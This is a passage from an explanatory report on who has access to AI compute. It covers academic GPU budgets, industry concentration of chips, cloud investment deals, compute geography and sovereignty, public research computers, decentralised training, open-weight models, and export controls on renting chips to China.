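They also surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. The sample is small, and respondents came through social media and word of mouth, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

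Most of the respondents had no budget for cloud computing, which is surprising because renting can cost much less than buying for a single training run. Khandelwal and colleagues compare a $130,000 machine with four H100s, which trains the one-billion-parameter model in eight days, with a $4,000 machine with two gaming GPUs, which takes 108 days. Renting four H100s for those eight days would cost about $1,900. They explain that owning is cheaper for a university that keeps its machines busy. An eight-GPU A100 machine cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one on Amazon's cloud for five years cost about $650,000. But a university that owns machines could still rent more for a few days when it needs them.

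More recent data suggest that academic researchers have gained faster hardware without using many more GPUs. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected data on the GPUs reported in 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences. The median hardware speed rose from 91 trillion FLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the peak speed of four A100s. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, only 11.7% reported nine or more. Australian universities average 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users of their research computers, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025).

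Four GPUs is also about what $100,000 a year can keep running day and night. That limit would matter less if researchers could do equally good work with four GPUs. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers with the most hardware had 84 to 90% of all the reported computing power but received only 27 to 32% of citations. Having ten times as much hardware was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking among papers on the same topic from the same year. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, also found that papers with more compute received more citations.

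So a small budget doesn't prevent influential research. But researchers choose questions they can afford to study, and a comparison of published papers can't include experiments nobody tried. Many papers also don't report what hardware was used, and those that do rarely report for how long. And citations of academic conference papers don't measure who can build the most capable models.

### How far behind companies are universities?

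*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined who published at 57 computer science conferences, using 171,394 papers. After deep learning took off in 2012, large technology companies and the 50 highest-ranked universities increased their presence at the major AI conferences. Lower-ranked universities lost ground to the large companies. Ahmed and Wahed attribute this to unequal access to compute, based partly on the papers' topics.

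Paper counts are an indirect measure of access to compute, since a theorist and a team with 1,000 GPUs can each publish a paper. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams from industry alone produced about 81%.

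The difference in everyday research was smaller. Among 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. Only about 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics, so many industry researchers worked with roughly what a good university could provide. The gap is widest for the largest models. The largest language-style model from an academic-led team, which was trained on protein sequences, used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest model, even though the team used a national supercomputer.

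Compute is only part of the reason for the gap between universities and industry. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that a large cluster needs specialised engineers, whom universities rarely employ, and that academics often prefer questions that don't need such a cluster. Renting chips changes neither. Universities also differ widely in funding. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that in the latest year, research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile of US computing departments that award doctorates, but hardly changed at the 25th. They also cite a count of notable models from 2024 in which industry produced nearly 90% and universities none.

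### Who owns the chips, and who uses them?

Companies now also own most AI hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 machines from 2019 to 2025, reports that companies' share of total performance rose rapidly while the share held by governments and universities fell.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These estimates combine chip makers' sales with company accounts and analysts' reports. They measure each chip by its peak speed, so they don't account for differences in memory or in how well each chip suits a particular job.

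All of these owners except Meta rent out chips, so the companies that use the most compute aren't always the ones that own it. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute the leading developers had at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute in H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
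| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million | Google's own chips |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million | Mostly Meta's own chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million | Mostly its own chips |

OpenAI rents almost all the chips it uses, but it may have had more compute available than the AI laboratory of Google, the company that owns the most chips. About half of Google's AI capacity goes to its cloud business, and much of the rest runs services such as search and advertising. Renting let OpenAI reach the front of the field without its own data centres, but only because it could raise tens of billions of dollars. It plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

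### How developers pay for it

Some of this money comes from the cloud companies. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships that Amazon and Google have with Anthropic. In these agreements, the cloud company invests billions of dollars and gets a stake in the developer or a share of its revenue. The developer also commits to spending much of the money on the investor's cloud.

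Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in an AI developer, which has to spend $4 billion of it renting the cloud company's machines. If those machines cost $3 billion to provide, the cloud company makes $1 billion on the rental and has in effect bought $5 billion of shares for $4 billion. It also gains a large customer, which helps justify building more data centres. The developer gets to use chips it couldn't have paid for from its revenue, but gives up part of its ownership and some of its freedom to choose other suppliers.

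FTC staff worried that such agreements could make it hard for a developer to switch cloud providers and could leave less compute for the developer's competitors. The agreements could also give a cloud company sensitive information about a developer whose products compete with its own.

Later contracts have been much larger. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, which gave up its right of first refusal to supply any more. A month later, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Nvidia-powered computing from Microsoft. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic also arranged in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year.

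The biggest developers now look less dependent on one partner than the FTC staff feared. OpenAI has added Amazon and Google to its suppliers, and Anthropic now rents from at least five companies. But a developer that owns no chips still depends on its suppliers, even if it has five, and several of those suppliers sell competing models.

The developers also don't control all the chips that run their models. When a business uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through a cloud company's own service, the cloud company runs them on its machines. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic counts all the revenue from these sales as its own, then pays for the compute and gives the cloud company a share. Until 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the compute. Either way, the developer may be unable to move these chips to research when it needs to.

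### Does the cloud widen access or concentrate control?

The cloud widens access to compute and also concentrates control of it. Small customers have more choice because they can rent compute for the $1,900 training run, which would otherwise require a $130,000 machine. However, five companies have 71% of the compute.

The claim that the cloud widens access to compute is strongest for short, small jobs. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences* (2025) describes the cloud as a good option for research groups that need a lot of compute briefly, but prohibitively expensive for leading-edge research. The claim weakens even for small jobs during a shortage like the one in early 2026, when customers who rent by the hour may find no chips available because others have reserved them on five-year contracts.

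Concentrated ownership is less clearly harmful by itself, since small customers may benefit from a very large provider's lower costs. The danger is that the owners can choose whom to serve. Google, for example, has to decide how many of its chips to give DeepMind and how many to rent to DeepMind's competitors. So far it has rented out a great many, presumably because it earns money from them. Owners could rent out fewer if they came to value their chips more for their own AI work than for the rent.

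### Which countries have AI compute?

The cloud raises the same issue between countries. A researcher in Nairobi can rent a GPU in Frankfurt, and the World Bank describes compute as highly tradable across borders. High-income countries had 77% of the world's shared data-centre capacity in June 2025, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%. People in poor countries can still train models on hardware abroad, but the price is the barrier, because an hour on an H100 costs about the same everywhere and their incomes are lower.

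Location matters more to governments. A country with no data centres depends on foreign ones staying open to it, and has little legal power over them. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), distinguish between how much AI compute is on a country's territory, whether domestic companies own the data centres, and whether domestic companies supply the chips. They used public information from nine leading cloud providers to record which kinds of chips each offered in each of its *cloud regions*, or groups of connected data centres.

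ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, of which 132 offered accelerators. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips suitable for training. The United States had 26 of the 132, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only South American country with any, and South Africa the only African one.

The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges that this method shows whether a region has a kind of chip but not how many. The United States has a fifth of the regions, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China. The EU has slightly more regions than the United States, but can have at most a small fraction of the United States' compute.

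Even fewer countries have data centres owned by domestic providers. The survey found them only in the United States, China and a handful of European countries, though it left out smaller local companies. Most of the chips come from Nvidia.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI now sell governments "sovereign" AI services, such as data centres that keep data within the country. These can give a government more control over its infrastructure and data, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute. But the same researchers concluded that buyers remain dependent on the sellers in the long term, CIO Dive reports. The EU is trying to use its own rules instead. Its Cloud and AI Development Act sets four levels of sovereignty, with stricter European ownership requirements for more sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press.

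### Can public computers fill the gap?

Governments can also give researchers compute directly. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot that offers researchers computing time and other resources from government and industry. Allen and Taufer report that it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version, and the centre is still working out how it will operate. ACCESS, a broader programme that shares research computers, has reached more than 2,000 institutions, but its current funding ends in 2027.

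If the $35 million were all spent on renting GPUs at $2.50 an hour each, it would keep about 1,600 running for a year. That would be a big help to researchers who have four GPUs, but it wouldn't let them compete with OpenAI, whose compute budget for 2026 is about 1,400 times as large.

Free compute also doesn't necessarily reach the people who have the least access to computing. Between 2014 and 2023, about 71% of users of the national research computers were at R1 universities, the most research-intensive US category, and these universities used about three quarters of the computing time. Researchers elsewhere may teach more, have fewer colleagues who know how to use a large machine, and have nobody to help them apply.

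Europe has chosen larger shared machines. By October 2025 the EU had picked 19 sites for *AI factories*, which give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers and help in using them. It also plans several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey mentioned a Swiss programme with 10,000 H100s for all the country's universities. At 40% utilisation, those chips could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, about a quarter of the compute used to train Grok 4. A single country could therefore do a training run close in size to the largest of recent years, but only if the machine were used for almost nothing else during that time.

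Whether that would be a good use of public money depends on the aim. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend using public compute for work that companies are likely to neglect, such as studying how large models work, making them safer, and building models for neglected diseases or languages with few speakers. Much of this work needs tens or hundreds of GPUs rather than 100,000.

### Could volunteers train a large model over the internet?

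Many people and small companies own a few GPUs each. If they could combine these over the internet, they might not need a data centre or a cloud contract. Slow connections make this difficult. In the example from the previous section, sending the results of each five-second step over a 20-megabit link took 27 minutes.

Participants can solve this by exchanging results less often. Each one trains its own copy of the model for, say, 500 steps, then they all combine their changes and continue from the same combined model. The 500 steps take about 42 minutes, so with the same connection, the chips spend about 61% of their time calculating instead of 0.3%. If the participants also compress each change from 16 bits to 4, the share rises to 86%. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of calculation.

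In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives 6 × 10²² FLOP for INTELLECT-1, almost exactly what the $100,000 budget buys. Covenant-72B, from 2026, was trained in a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join without asking permission. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which by the same estimate took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or a thousandth of Grok 4's compute.

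Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in training runs over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year. It concludes that training at the scale of the leading models is technically feasible this way, but that organisers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. The growth rates also suggest that catching up will be hard. If the largest data-centre runs grow fivefold a year, internet runs would take about five years to close a 1,000-fold gap, gaining a factor of four each year. They would have to sustain 20-fold growth throughout, which gets harder once the enthusiasts have joined and the organisers have to pay everyone else.

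*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large companies can use the same methods to connect their own data centres. This would help a company that can't get enough power at one site. The methods could therefore help the companies with the most compute at least as much as they help volunteers.

### Using models that someone else trained

Most people who want to use advanced AI don't need to train it. They can pay a company for each answer, or download an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters, and run it themselves. Academics have been moving toward using existing models for years. Google released BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying it or related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 70 to 80% of researchers used GPUs for jobs such as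 adapting existing models, running them, or training small ones. Only 17% trained language or vision models from scratch, and all of those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

Someone with no training budget can also use an open-weight model that is nearly as good as the best closed ones. Since January 2026, open-weight models have been about four months behind leading closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

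The biggest open models still need more hardware than most academics have. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes, while four A100s hold at most 320. Eight rented H100s hold 640 gigabytes and cost about $20 an hour, so the cloud suits this kind of job. Smaller models may be enough for many purposes. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think performs about as well as Grok 4 on several tests, even though it has only 32 billion parameters, nearly 90 times fewer than Grok 4. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy have also set up partnerships that let some American researchers use grants to pay for access to commercial models.

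But researchers can't tell from a finished model alone how it should have been trained. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an influential 2021 model that connects images with text. Researchers at first attributed much of its success to its training objective, the rule that scores the model's outputs during training. Controlled experiments two or three years later found that the objective mattered less than they had thought. If more groups had been able to train such models, they might have discovered this sooner. Researchers who use other people's models also depend on companies continuing to publish them, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training may prefer to sell access instead.

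### Renting chips across borders

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. Its central estimate for chips smuggled through 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including that central estimate would bring China's share to about 8%. Nobody has a comparable figure for rented chips.

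A company that can't legally buy a chip may still be able to rent it over the internet, because export controls apply to goods, software and technical information that cross a border. If a Chinese company rents GPUs in Malaysia, the chips are shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia and stay there. Only the customer's instructions, data and results go to and from China. The US Commerce Department, which runs the controls, has long treated such rentals as a service rather than an export of the machine.

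The US government has tried to narrow this gap several times. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers are and report those who train very large models. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced caps on how much AI compute most countries could import, which would also have limited how much data centres there could rent out. The Trump administration withdrew the caps that May, but warned that a provider may need a licence if it knows a Chinese customer will use its chips to train AI for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning doesn't cover ordinary commercial training.

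The Remote Access Security Act would go further by changing the export control law to let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled chips as well as for their export. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would give the department a clear legal basis for deciding which foreign rentals to restrict, but would not itself ban any.

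In the same month, the administration loosened the rules on buying chips. The Commerce Department began case-by-case reviews of exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could allow up to a million chips. A Chinese company that can buy H200s has less reason to rent them abroad, though it might still rent newer chips that it can't buy.

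Supporters of restrictions on renting argue that it makes little sense to keep a chip out of China while letting Chinese companies train models on it remotely. A reasonable reply is that the provider of a rented chip can monitor how much compute a customer uses and cut off access, which nobody can do with a chip already in China. This works only if the provider knows who the customer is, and a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary or broker in another country. A licence requirement would have the same problem, so either policy depends on providers checking their customers' identities.
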